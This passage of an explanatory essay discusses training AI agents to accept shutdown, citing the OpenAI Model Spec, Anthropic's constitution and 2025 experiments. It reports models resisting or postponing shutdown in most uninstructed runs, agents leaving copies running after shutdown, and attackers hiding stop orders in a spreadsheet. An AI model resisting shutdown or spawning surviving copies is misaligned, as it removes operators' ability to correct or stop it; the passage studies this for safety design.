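A reader of the LessWrong post asked about subagents, which an agent could leave running after its own shutdown. One of the researchers replied that POST alone guarantees nothing about this, but added that if an agent copied itself, the copies would also be neutral, and people would probably notice them because the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them.

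### Training an agent to obey

Soldiers also stop because they think they have a duty to obey. Developers can train a similar deference into an agent directly. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave, including when someone tries to stop them.

Under the September 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model must not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of its own. It must also disregard an instruction if a later one from someone with the same authority contradicts it, so "stop" cancels an earlier "fix this bug".

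In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may say it disagrees but may not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values that it does not detect. It wants Claude to comply even when confident in its own judgement. Anthropic is trying to avoid what happens in the off-switch game, where the robot stops deferring when it becomes more reliable than the human.

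These documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the agent refused or postponed a shutdown in a few replies, even after it had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Deference also depends on the wording of an instruction. Thorstad reviews shutdown experiments by Palisade Research in which three 2025 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to accept a shutdown. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Thorstad concludes that the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models tested. That describes the results fairly, but an operator who left out the instruction would have met frequent resistance from all three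 models.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon hold in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the utility an agent loses by evading a shutdown should be infinitely larger than anything at stake in its task. No repair, however valuable, could then justify ignoring the order.

Very strong deference is a problem because an agent is rarely certain who sent an order. Suppose finishing the repair is worth 45 and obeying a genuine order is worth 50. The agent stops only if it thinks the order is at least 90% likely to be genuine. If the developer raises the value of obeying to 5,000, a chance of about 1% is enough. If the value is infinite, the agent has to stop for any order that has even a slight chance of being genuine, including one an attacker has hidden in a spreadsheet.

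A developer could instead apply this absolute duty only to orders that pass a signature check. Planted text would then have little effect, but an operator who had lost the key, or who typed "stop" in a panic without signing it, would have to rely on the agent's ordinary deference or kill the process from outside.
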